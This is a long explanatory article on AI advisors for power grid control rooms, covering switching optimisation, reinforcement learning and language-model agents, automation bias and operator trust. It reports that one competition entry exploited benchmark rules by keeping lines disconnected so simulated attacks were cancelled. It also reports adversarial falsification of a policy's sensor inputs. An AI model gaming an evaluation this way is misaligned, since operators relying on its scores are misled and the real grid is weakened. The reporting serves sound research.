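The example grid operates at 220 kilovolts, and each low-impedance connection has 5.8 ohms of reactance and 0.58 ohms of resistance. The plants hold the voltage at Coast at 102% of nominal, and the city also draws 200 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power. The city's voltage must stay above 95% of nominal in normal operation and above 90% after a failure. A line's heating depends on its current, so the AC rows below show current as the megawatts it would deliver at nominal voltage with no reactive power.

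| | Tie closed | Tie open | Tie open, capacitor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast–North pair, DC (limit 580 MW) | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| Coast–North pair, AC (limit 580 MW) | 643 | 539 | 520 |
| Most loaded line after one failure, DC (limit 460 MW) | 474 | 429 | 429 |
| Most loaded line after one failure, AC (limit 460 MW) | 518 | 470 | 451 |
| City voltage, AC (minimum 95%) | 95.2% | 94.6% | 96.6% |

Opening the tie passes the DC test but fails the AC one. With the tie open, power takes a higher-impedance path, which lowers the city's voltage to 94.6%. At a lower voltage the same power needs more current, so a line failure would overload the surviving line. Supplying 100 Mvar from a capacitor bank in the city fixes both problems and keeps the voltage above 94% if any one line fails. The advisor therefore recommends switching on the capacitor and then opening the tie. Without any switching, the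 operator would have to replace about 100 MW of imports with more expensive local generation.

The DC figures in this example are about 4 to 9% too low. DC results are typically within 1 or 2% of AC results but can be off by up to about 25%, according to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 review by NESO, Britain's grid company. NESO also reports that AC power flow takes 18 times as long as DC on a network the size of its own. Advisors therefore commonly use DC to screen many candidates and AC to check the few that remain.

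### A systematic search: TenneT's GridOptions

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that TenneT built to find switching plans for the next day. Its first version covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations and many solar parks. The program uses TenneT's grid model and forecasts of generation and demand for each time step of the day.

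The program first discards arrangements that open more than three couplers, leave a busbar with fewer than two connections to the rest of the grid, or would let a single failure cut off part of the grid. It then runs DC load flows for the remaining arrangements at every time step, both with everything in service and with each element out in turn. Among those that stay within limits, it favours the ones that do so for many hours in a row, because operators prefer not to switch often.

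It then treats the day as a route-planning problem. Each arrangement at each time step is a point on the map, and moving from one point to the next carries a penalty based on line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching. A shortest-path algorithm finds the route through the day with the lowest total penalty. Because the result depends on the weight of each factor, the program repeats the calculation with many random sets of weights.

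This produces far too many plans for anyone to read, and many are nearly identical. The program groups them by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group, such as the one with the lowest line loading and the one with the least switching. Engineers call this quality-diversity search because it looks for good solutions that differ from each other rather than a single best one. About 20 to 30 plans remain, and the AC power flow program that TenneT uses in daily operations checks them. Operators see a table with a row of hourly values for each plan. It shows the highest loading with and without a failure, how many substations need switching and how many couplers are open. Operators can open any hour to see the individual failures behind the figures.

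Showing several plans lets operators use information that the program lacks. An operator who knows that one substation's switches have been unreliable can choose a plan that avoids that substation, even if line loading is slightly higher. A table of plans makes the trade-offs visible, but user tests are needed to find out whether operators choose well from it.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. On one example day, the default arrangement would have left the grid insecure for many hours, but switching two substations in the morning solved the problem in all but one time step. They left a systematic count over many congested days to a later article, so these results do not show how often the tool succeeds.

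In the first deployment, TenneT ran the full search offline on past days and drew up a fixed shortlist of plans, which it could revise about once a month after discussing new plans with operators. Each day the tool only ran the AC check on the shortlist and displayed the results. TenneT chose this approach because the full search was slow, and a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening would have overloaded the operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it. The shortlist gives up some performance, because the best plan for an unusual day may not be on it, but operators can study the options in advance without a deadline.

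The first version's search also leaves out voltage and the angle across an open coupler, which can be too large for the coupler to close safely. It can propose switches that nobody can operate remotely. Its forecasts can also be wrong, and the paper recommends testing plans again on real-time data.

### How far grid companies have taken switching optimisation

NESO's review found switching optimisation tools partly developed and in operation at 13 grid companies, but the technology is less mature than that number makes it look. Suppliers had offered live products for less than three years. Most companies used the tools in planning, often with support staff who ran the simulations and then advised the operators. NESO interviewed nine grid companies and six suppliers and took the rest of its information from published material. It did not state how many of the 13 companies it had interviewed.

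NESO found no tool that automatically and accurately handles line loading, voltage and stability together on a large grid. Most tools were also poorly connected to the energy management system. Suppliers commonly had to build a separate copy of the network model, so a tool can base its recommendation on a model that differs from the one on the operator's screen. NESO planned to have a DC-based tool for line overloads by March 2028 and to keep adding functions until 2036.

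Even simple tools can save large sums. One North American company saved $100 million in congestion costs, according to the review. NESO estimated that combining two or three switching actions could save it a further 1 to 3% of its balancing costs, or up to £75 million a year. In academic studies, potential savings reach 50% of congestion costs, but the plans behind such estimates require more simultaneous switching than operators could carry out.

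### Learning from simulated practice

In reinforcement learning, a program practises on a simulated grid and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. Most researchers use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid company RTE, which usually advances in steps of five minutes. At each step the program receives the state, which can include line loadings, generation, demand and switch positions. It chooses an action, such as rearranging a substation, switching a line, changing a plant's output or doing nothing. The simulator calculates the new flows and returns a reward. Training looks for a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, with the highest expected value of

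r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. This teaches the program to avoid an action that relieves a line now but causes a blackout two hours later. Training is slow, but a trained policy can respond almost instantly.

RTE and its partners used the simulator for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network from 2019 to 2023. The first used a small test grid with 14 substations. Later rounds added larger grids, sudden line failures and changes in the mix of generation. In 2021 programs also had to give a confidence estimate for their actions. Teams from Baidu and Huawei, with little background in power engineering, were among the best. But the winning programs combined learning with expert rules and brute-force simulation. In 2022 the best programs still failed more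 than 30% of the test scenarios.

Results have improved since then. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a method known for playing board games, to the 14-substation grid. Their program explores a tree of possible actions and their consequences before it acts. It kept the grid running for 98.4% of a 28-day scenario on average, compared with 91.8% for the best method without look-ahead and 10.5% for doing nothing. These are averages of the best point in each of four training runs, so they probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

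A reward based only on whether the grid survived gave the 98.4% result, while one that combined several goals reached only about 56%. Line loadings alone were enough as input, and adding voltages and other measurements slowed learning. A version that searched without any learned guidance still lasted nearly 90% of the time, so much of the program's success seems to come from the simulator that Zetto and colleagues gave it to search with.

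The strongest evidence for this comes from a competition held in 2026 on a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg et al., 2026) describes an entry with no learned policy. The program uses DC formulas and optimisation to propose actions, simulates ten minutes of grid operation under each with AC power flow, and applies the best. It survived 189 of 208 simulated weeks in the final test, and 99% of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. The team had tried adding learned components to propose actions, rank them or choose them directly, and found no detectable benefit. They caution that this finding applies to the models they tested, not to learning in general.

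A failure in 9% of weeks would be intolerable on a real grid, but the scenarios are deliberately harsh. A simulated attacker disconnects lines in each of three regions, with attacks scheduled about 32 hours apart. However, the rules also help the program, because an attack is cancelled if one of the lines it could target in that region is already out. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore had the program keep one such line disconnected in each region whenever loading allowed. In their own tests on 764 scenarios, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706. Disconnecting lines doesn't prevent a real storm, so an operator who kept three out would only weaken the grid. The team reported the trick, but a program trained by trial and error could find a similar one without its designers noticing.

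Benchmarks also tend to use correct measurements. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, falsified the inputs of a trained program on the 14-substation grid while leaving the grid unchanged. With random errors, such as a reading stuck at zero for half an hour, the program usually kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time, though it took more actions to do so. It also coped well with distortions of at most 10% that the researchers calculated to make its preferred action look less attractive.

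The first program kept less than 30% of its normal performance against a second program trained to mislead it. This adversary chose when to attack and could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which a state estimator might well catch. The test is therefore closer to a cyberattack than to ordinary instrument faults, but it shows that good results under random errors are little evidence of how a program will handle deliberate ones.

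A learned policy also recommends actions without giving reasons that an operator could examine, and it may become unreliable when the company builds a new line or changes a substation. NESO lists both weaknesses among the drawbacks of machine learning for this purpose. Simulating the proposed action helps with both, because the operator can at least see the predicted result on the current grid.

### Language models that run grid studies

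A language model is bad at solving thousands of simultaneous equations on its own, so developers connect it to a solver. The resulting system is called an agent. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as working in a loop of observing, reasoning, acting and updating its memory. For the congestion at Coast, the operator could type a request to relieve the overload without changing any plant's output. The model would get the list of available switches from the software, choose the tie, and have the software run a power flow with it open. After reading that the city's voltage was too low, it could try the capacitor and then write up the result. *PFAgent* (2026) describes the manual version of this work, in which an engineer selects a case, changes loads or switches, reruns the power flow, inspects the results and saves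 them.

Language models give much better recommendations when they can use a solver. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models cases in which an AC power flow calculation could not find a solution because the grid was short of reactive power, a condition that can accompany voltage collapse. The models had at most ten moves to adjust generator voltages, transformers and devices such as capacitors. On a European test grid with 46 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% when it had to commit to all its moves without feedback, and 100% when it could test moves with a solver. Claude Opus 5 went from 47.8% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol's median run with tools took about a minute and a half, which is fast enough for many real-time decisions.

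These scores come from one run per model on each case, and the researchers had selected cases that were solvable within ten moves. Even with no failures in 46 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. A case could also count as solved with voltages outside the normal range, so opening the tie without the capacitor could have counted as a success.

One of the tools also simulated up to 12 possible moves on request and ranked them by how far each brought the grid towards a solution. The model had instructions to propose the top-ranked move. Mansutti and colleagues compared different ways of using language models but did not compare them with a simple script that always took the top-ranked move, so it is unclear how much the models themselves contributed.

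Splitting the job among several copies of a model, one to diagnose, one to test and one to decide, did not help the best models and roughly doubled their cost. It made some weaker models worse. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 63% of cases as a single agent but only 15% as a team, largely because it often failed to return its final answer in the required format. In a control room, this kind of failure would be a nuisance but fairly safe, since the operator would see that there was no recommendation.

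A more dangerous error is to overlook a threat and report that the grid is secure. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false-safe conclusion. It gave agents only 80 simulations to find the 20 worst pairs of simultaneous line failures among 1,035 on a 39-substation grid. GPT-5.5 found 30% of them on average, with large differences between cases. A simple rule, testing the most heavily loaded lines first, found 52%, and random picking found 8%. None of the four language models proposed a remedy for the dangers it found, although each had a tool for changing power plants' output.

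Other benchmarks also suggest that reasoning is a weakness. In *PowerBench* (2026), models did reasonably well on questions about a single device but struggled when they had to combine information about several. Many failures came after a model had retrieved the evidence it needed. An operator who checks only that an advisor has cited the right measurements could therefore miss these mistakes.

The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in these tests and would probably do better, but a high score from a single run does not show that a model will get the same case right every time. Mansutti and colleagues point out that a language model's output can vary between runs even when the simulator's does not. A grid company should therefore run the same congestion case many times, with small changes in wording and load, before relying on an agent.

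### What a power flow can and cannot verify

A solver can check a plan equally well whether it came from an exhaustive search or a language model's lucky guess. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses a program to recompute the physics of each proposed solution and gives no points for the agent's written explanation. An advisor can run the same kind of check before it shows an operator anything. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes agents whose results go through a shared checker, which identifies partial repairs as partial.

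AC power flow can check line loadings, voltages, generator limits and whether every customer remains connected, now and after each failure on the list. It describes a steady state, so other programs have to test whether the generators would stay synchronized during the seconds after a fault. All these results hold only for the grid in the model.

At Coast, for example, a faulty meter might show the city using 1,000 MW when it is using 1,100 MW. The plan would pass the solver's check, but if one line then failed, its twin would overload. Running the calculation again, or on a different solver, would give the same wrong answer because the data would be the same. Only other measurements could reveal the error, and the state estimator might still miss it if it had too few of them nearby. The error could also be in the model, as it was at MISO in August 2003, when the model showed lines in service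 that were out.

Work on the grid can also invalidate a plan. A crew might be repairing the tie's circuit breaker, which then can't open for another hour. Or technicians might be about to take one Coast–North line out of service under a permit that never reached the energy management system. The risk is greater when a plan reconnects equipment, because people may be working on a line that the model shows as available.

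Protection settings are another common omission. In the plan with the capacitor, the worst failure leaves 451 MW on one line, a load the metal can withstand for 15 minutes. If a relay on that line is set to trip at 440 MW, it will disconnect the line almost at once and start a cascade that the power flow did not predict. Something similar happened in 2003. The Task Force found that a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line because high current and low voltage looked like a short circuit, although there was none.

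Grid companies can reduce these gaps by giving the advisor access to work permits and relay settings, and by having it refuse to recommend switching where either is missing, but those records can also be out of date. An operator with three minutes to review a plan that has passed an AC check will therefore usually gain little by rechecking the flows. The operator can learn more by checking whether the measurements around Coast agree with each other, whether anyone is working there and whether the relays allow the flows the plan relies on.

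## Whether operators accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones

An operator's checks on a recommendation are useful only if they lead to the right answer. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are four possible outcomes, since the advice can be right or wrong and the operator can accept or reject it in either case.

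| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | A good plan goes ahead | Under-use: the operator loses a good plan |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: a bad plan goes ahead | The operator catches the error |

Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance, because an operator who checks too little will accept bad plans along with good ones. It also causes errors that the table doesn't cover, in which the advisor fails to report a problem and the operator doesn't look for one. Under-reliance can also do damage, because an operator who rejects a good plan may choose a worse one or run out of time.

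Calling recommendations "right" or "wrong" is a simplification. In the congestion example at Coast, opening the tie and switching on the capacitor was right, and opening the tie alone was wrong because it left the city's voltage too low. Load shedding in the city would also have removed the overload, but it would have been bad advice because switching could remove it without disconnecting anyone.

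The share of advice that operators accept is a poor measure of how well they tell good advice from bad. Suppose an advisor is right in 90 cases out of 100, and two operators each accept 82 of its recommendations. The first accepts 81 good ones and one bad one, while the second accepts 73 good ones and nine bad ones. If both find a good plan of their own in 80% of the cases where they reject the advice, the first has a good plan in about 95 cases and the second in about 87, fewer than the 90 the second would have had by accepting everything.

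### Trials on the grid

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool), which uses a neural network to recommend remedial actions when the contingency analysis finds a violation. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of ACAT in a replica control room with one participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which apparently describes the same trial, identifies the participant as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities.

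After a training session, the participant solved seven scenarios on a standard test grid, both with and without ACAT, and never repeated a scenario on the same day. The researchers recorded the time taken, the violations that remained and an "action penalty" for how much the participant changed the grid. They also monitored the participant's heart rate and gave questionnaires on trust and workload after each trial.

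ACAT did not clearly help. The participant solved one of the seven scenarios from memory. In the other six, the participant averaged 9.1 minutes with ACAT and 7.8 without it, and was slower with ACAT in four. The action penalty was higher with ACAT in four of the seven. In five scenarios, trust in ACAT averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 on a five-point scale, about one point below trust in the written procedures.

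The participant had good reasons for this low trust. ACAT identified locations by their numbers in the computer model, which the participant had to translate into substation names. It also recommended load shedding too often, and the participant solved every scenario without shedding load. Wenskovitch and colleagues call the participant's avoidance of the tool disuse, the usual research term for under-use. But rejecting unnecessary load shedding is the right decision. The researchers did not grade each recommendation as right or wrong, so their results can't be used to fill in the table above.

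Two scenarios show why acceptance, trust and performance should be measured separately. In one, where a transformer failure overloaded part of the grid, the action penalty was about half as large with ACAT, although the participant took nearly twice as long and still trusted the tool less than the procedures. The participant had already solved that scenario without ACAT, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In the other, the participant found a plan that removed every violation in a test copy of the grid, but then carried out a simpler plan that nobody had checked. The participant believed the simpler plan would be enough, but violations remained.

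*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports on experiments with ACAT and operations engineering staff. Measured by one version of the action penalty, a person with ACAT did at least as well as a person alone in 57% of scenarios, and better than ACAT alone in 83%. These percentages match four scenarios out of seven and five out of six, so they may come largely from the same small trial. They suggest that the person improved on ACAT's advice more reliably than ACAT improved the person's decisions.

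TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions, its tool for comparing switching plans for the coming day, was more favourable. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the last tasks and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. Performance scores averaged 90 out of 100, and trust and acceptance averaged 69.

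Only three of the eight participants rated the tool's workload and usability, and the researchers chose two of them because they had done so well on the tasks. The three gave it a usability score of 92 and a workload score of zero. The workload score probably reflects the test conditions more than the workload operators would face on a busy evening shift.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation also included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice. The evaluation shows that operators can navigate GridOptions and are fairly willing to use it, but not whether they would notice a bad plan.

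The GridOptions evaluation was part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. By September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' trust and workload, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research website. The report includes no results from operators. Bessa, the project's coordinator, described plans in *AINETUS* (2026) to integrate the project's software at RTE in April 2026. The project runs until March 2027.

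### What a better trial would measure

Small trials are good at finding defects. One competent user can discover that a tool gives numbers where operators need names, and developers can fix this before further testing. TenneT tested every current user, so its results do not depend on a lucky choice of operators. But it tested them in easy situations, and testing more operators on the same tasks would not have shown how they respond to bad advice.

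Measuring that takes many encounters with wrong recommendations. If operators accept about 30% of them, researchers need roughly 80 independent encounters to estimate the figure to within ten percentage points:

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81

Twenty operators could supply 80 responses to bad advice if each worked through 20 cases and the advice was bad in four of them. The trial would need somewhat more than that, because one person's answers are not fully independent. A grid company the size of TenneT may not have 20 suitable operators to spare, so several companies would probably have to run the trial together.

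Researchers in other fields already plant errors in this way. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a simulated AI helped participants choose between targets. In every eight trials, it suggested the best target five times, a weaker one twice and the worst one once. Participants got no feedback after each trial, so they could not simply learn how often it was wrong. A grid trial could similarly have the AI suggest a mix of good, wasteful and dangerous plans.

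A trial with many planted errors makes participants more suspicious than they would be at work, where a good advisor might be wrong once a month, so it would probably underestimate automation bias. Researchers could reduce this problem by hiding a few errors among the recommendations in ordinary training sessions over several months.

A trial should also compare ways of sharing authority. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom experiment on ordering stock with three arrangements. In the first, participants decided after seeing a recommendation from conventional software. In the second, they also saw a language model's recommendation and reasons before deciding. In the third, they gave the model guidance. A similar grid trial would have operators handle the same overload alone, with the advisor's recommendations, and by approving or rejecting its proposed actions. It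 would also record what the advisor would have done alone.

### Automation bias in larger experiments

Experiments in aviation and medicine have measured how people respond to wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded to the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

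Experience helps people reject wrong recommendations, but only partly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 scans. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A senior grid operator would probably catch more bad plans than a junior one, but could still miss many.

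The evidence on workload is less consistent. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people who watched an automated monitoring system while steering a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel often missed the system's failures. People who only watched the system did much better. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that wrong computer advice led 120 medical students to make more prescribing errors, but that interruptions and more complicated cases did not make the effect larger.

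One possible explanation is that workload matters most when a person has to attend to several tasks at once. The students could return to a prescription after an interruption, but someone steering an aircraft can't look at two displays at the same time. An operator who is on the phone to a substation while a recommendation is on the screen is more like the pilot.

In the large experiment closest to grid control-room work, 47 people responded to faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some of them with AI recommendations (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*). The AI improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers warned of over-reliance. They reported increased awareness of the plant's state in the abstract, but a potential for reduced awareness in the introduction. They also cite an earlier nuclear-plant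 experiment in which decision support cut the errors of 32 graduate students by 25%.

These results are compatible with strong automation bias. If an advisor is right often enough, people who accept nearly all its recommendations will do better on average than people working alone, but much worse when it is wrong, which on a grid could mean a blackout.

### People with AI compared with the better of the two

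Most trials compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't. A harder test is whether the pair shows complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that allowed this comparison.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, it fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

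Two experiments in the meta-analysis illustrate this. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews had no good basis for overruling it.

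ACAT's user was better than ACAT at judging when shedding load was unnecessary. Newer advisors that search thousands of plans and check them with AC power flow are probably better than an operator at finding ways to relieve an overload. The meta-analysis suggests that an operator who second-guesses the plans they find will often make the result worse.

An important limit of this argument is that people and the AI had the same information in many of the experiments. An operator may have information the advisor lacks, such as a telephone call reporting that a crew is working on a line the advisor treats as available. The operator can then improve on an advisor that is much better at calculating flows, but only by overruling it because of such information.

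Newer medical research supports the main result but also shows ways to avoid it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. The median diagnostic score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional-resources group. This looks like under-use, since the doctors gained almost nothing from a model that diagnosed better than they did. A doctor who types a few narrow questions may also never see the model's full analysis.

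Dividing the work between AI and people can produce much better results. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, an AI sorted breast scans by risk. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that this method found 29% more cancers than the standard reading of every scan by two radiologists, with 44% less reading. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so the sorting does not account for the whole result. Still, the trial shows that a company can gain from deciding where people should look, as well as from showing them advice.

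Another approach is to combine independent answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, merged doctors' diagnoses with those of several language models by a fixed rule, and the mixed groups outperformed groups of only doctors or only models. People and models tended to make different mistakes. The approach depends on doctors reaching their diagnoses before they see the models' answers, because otherwise they may repeat the models' errors.

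### How trust forms, falls and recovers

Wenskovitch and colleagues distinguish three layers of trust: an operator's general attitude to automation, adjustments to that attitude for the situation, and learning from experience with the particular tool. This learning can be very quick. In the first ACAT scenario, the participant rated the tool about as reliable, competent and understandable as the written procedures. The ratings dropped in the next trial, a hard scenario in which the usual contingency analysis failed and only ACAT and the procedures were left, then settled over the later trials.

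People often view automated advice favourably at first and judge it more harshly after they see it fail. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that people who saw an aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was more reliable than they were. Explaining why the aid might err restored some trust, but it also led people to rely on the aid more when this was not justified. Lee and Moray (1992) found that trust over repeated runs of a simulated juice plant fell when a fault appeared, then recovered gradually but not completely.

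A simple model shows why even a good advisor can struggle to regain trust. Let trust be a number T between 0 and 1, and after each recommendation let it move part of the way towards the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for an error:

new T = T + k × (result − T)

Suppose k is 0.05 after a success and 0.3 after a visible error, because errors make a stronger impression. An operator's trust would fall from 0.9 to 0.63 after one error and would need 26 good recommendations in a row to return to 0.9. An advisor that is right 95% of the time errs about once in 20 recommendations, so trust would usually fall again before it had recovered. These numbers are illustrative, but if errors reduce trust this much, an operator will trust the advisor less than its track record justifies.

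Experience on shift teaches grid operators a lot about advice that is awkward or slow but very little about advice that is dangerous, because they often cannot see the dangerous errors. Suppose a bad plan leaves the grid without N-1 security for an hour, and the critical line has a one in 10,000 chance of tripping in that time. The line will almost certainly not trip, and the operator will probably remember the plan as a success.

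A grid company can help operators judge recommendations better by checking past ones against better data the next day and showing operators the results. The checks should include rejected plans, because an operator who turns down a good plan would otherwise never find out. Operators could then learn in which situations the advisor tends to fail, which is more useful than a general sense that it is good or bad.

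### Whether the proposed remedies improve decisions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations, which designers often propose as the remedy for people relying on AI too much or too little. Participants judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further gain and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI did together.

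Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes with an AI's suggested exit. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation made checking the exit much easier than solving the maze. When checking took nearly as much work as solving, explanations helped little.

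At Coast, an advisor might explain that opening the tie will move power away from the overloaded lines. That explanation is true and persuasive, but it would not help the operator notice that the plan left out the capacitor. A display showing the city's voltage at 94.6%, next to its lower limit of 95%, would reveal the error in seconds. The advisor should show the results that could prove its plan wrong and list what it has not checked, such as work permits and relay settings.

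Where this evidence appears also matters. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Australian Research in Power Systems Transition (AR-PST) Topic 3 Stage 5*, tracked the eyes of two participants in training scenarios at Australia's grid company, AEMO, where each workstation has seven screens. One participant spent two and a half minutes investigating an alarm, moving between the alarm list, a diagram of the grid, a market display and live measurements. The study examined current practice rather than AI advice, but an operator who has to search this widely to check a recommendation may be tempted to simply accept it.

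Telling people how confident an AI is has improved their decisions in some studies but not others. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people relied on an AI more when it reported high confidence than when it reported low confidence. Their decisions did not become more accurate, because people were no better than the AI at the cases it was unsure about. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with a language model. When the model's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers.

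A low-confidence warning is therefore most useful when the operator has a better source of guidance, such as a written procedure or an on-call engineer. The confidence figure also has to be accurate, meaning that about nine in ten plans marked 90% turn out to be good. Even then, it doesn't account for anything missing from the advisor's data, such as work permits.

TenneT's remedy was to offer operators several plans. Viebahn and colleagues argue that showing evidence for and against a range of options reduces both over-reliance and under-use, because operators have to compare plans instead of saying yes or no to one. Their evaluation did not test this. An older study of airline pilots gives the idea some support. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 pilots plan routes around bad weather with different versions of a computer aid. In one case where the computer proposed a poor route, pilots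 who saw the proposal at once were more likely to choose it than those who first explored routes themselves.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested lists of possible answers more directly. The lists grew longer when the AI was less certain, and people who used them were more accurate than people who saw lists of a fixed length. Participants classified things such as images, where one answer is correct, so the result may not carry over to switching plans. A list also does not protect against an error in the network model, which can make all 20 plans wrong at once, and their variety may make the operator more confident.

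Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice has the clearest effect on over-reliance, but it can lead them to under-use the advice instead. In *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Together, the three methods reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, though people liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they were asked for a provisional answer first, whether the AI was right or wrong.

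For day-ahead planning, operators could sketch a plan before they open the advisor's list, then look closely at any differences. In real time, it may be better to ask them for less than a full plan. Koster and colleagues propose a design for sudden outages in which the operator first tells the program which region to work on and how long it may take, and the program then searches within those limits. The operator could also state which lines have crews on them. This would bring what only the operator knows into the plan without asking for a complete solution that the operator might then feel obliged to defend. The researchers have not yet measured the design's effect on decisions.

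Operators can also practise with bad advice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Grid companies already train operators for emergencies on simulators and could include recommendations with realistic errors, such as a plan that opens the tie at Coast but leaves out the capacitor. By recording which good and bad plans each operator accepts, they could also begin to collect the evidence missing from the grid trials.

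## Whether a person has time to approve or object

An operator who can tell good advice from bad still needs time to do so. If a person is to settle an action, four steps have to fit between the first sign of trouble and the moment when it is too late to act:

detection + diagnosis + choice + execution < time available

In the city with two lines, the surviving line can carry 900 MW for 15 minutes. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to notice and confirm the trip, three to work out how it has affected the rest of the grid and four to choose a remedial action. Local power plants then need five minutes to raise their output by 150 MW. The total is 14 minutes, so one long telephone call could use up the remaining minute. An AI advisor might diagnose the problem and propose a plan in 30 seconds. Even if the operator reviews the plan for three minutes, the total drops to ten and a half minutes.

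A fast advisor can therefore leave operators more time to decide. But it can't make power plants respond faster, and when the whole response must happen within about a minute, operators may not have time for even a short review.

### Half an hour of oscillations in Spain

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, convened 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the event the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

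Long power lines consume reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so reducing the flow on them raises the voltage. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, relied on operators instead of automatic controllers to switch its reactors.

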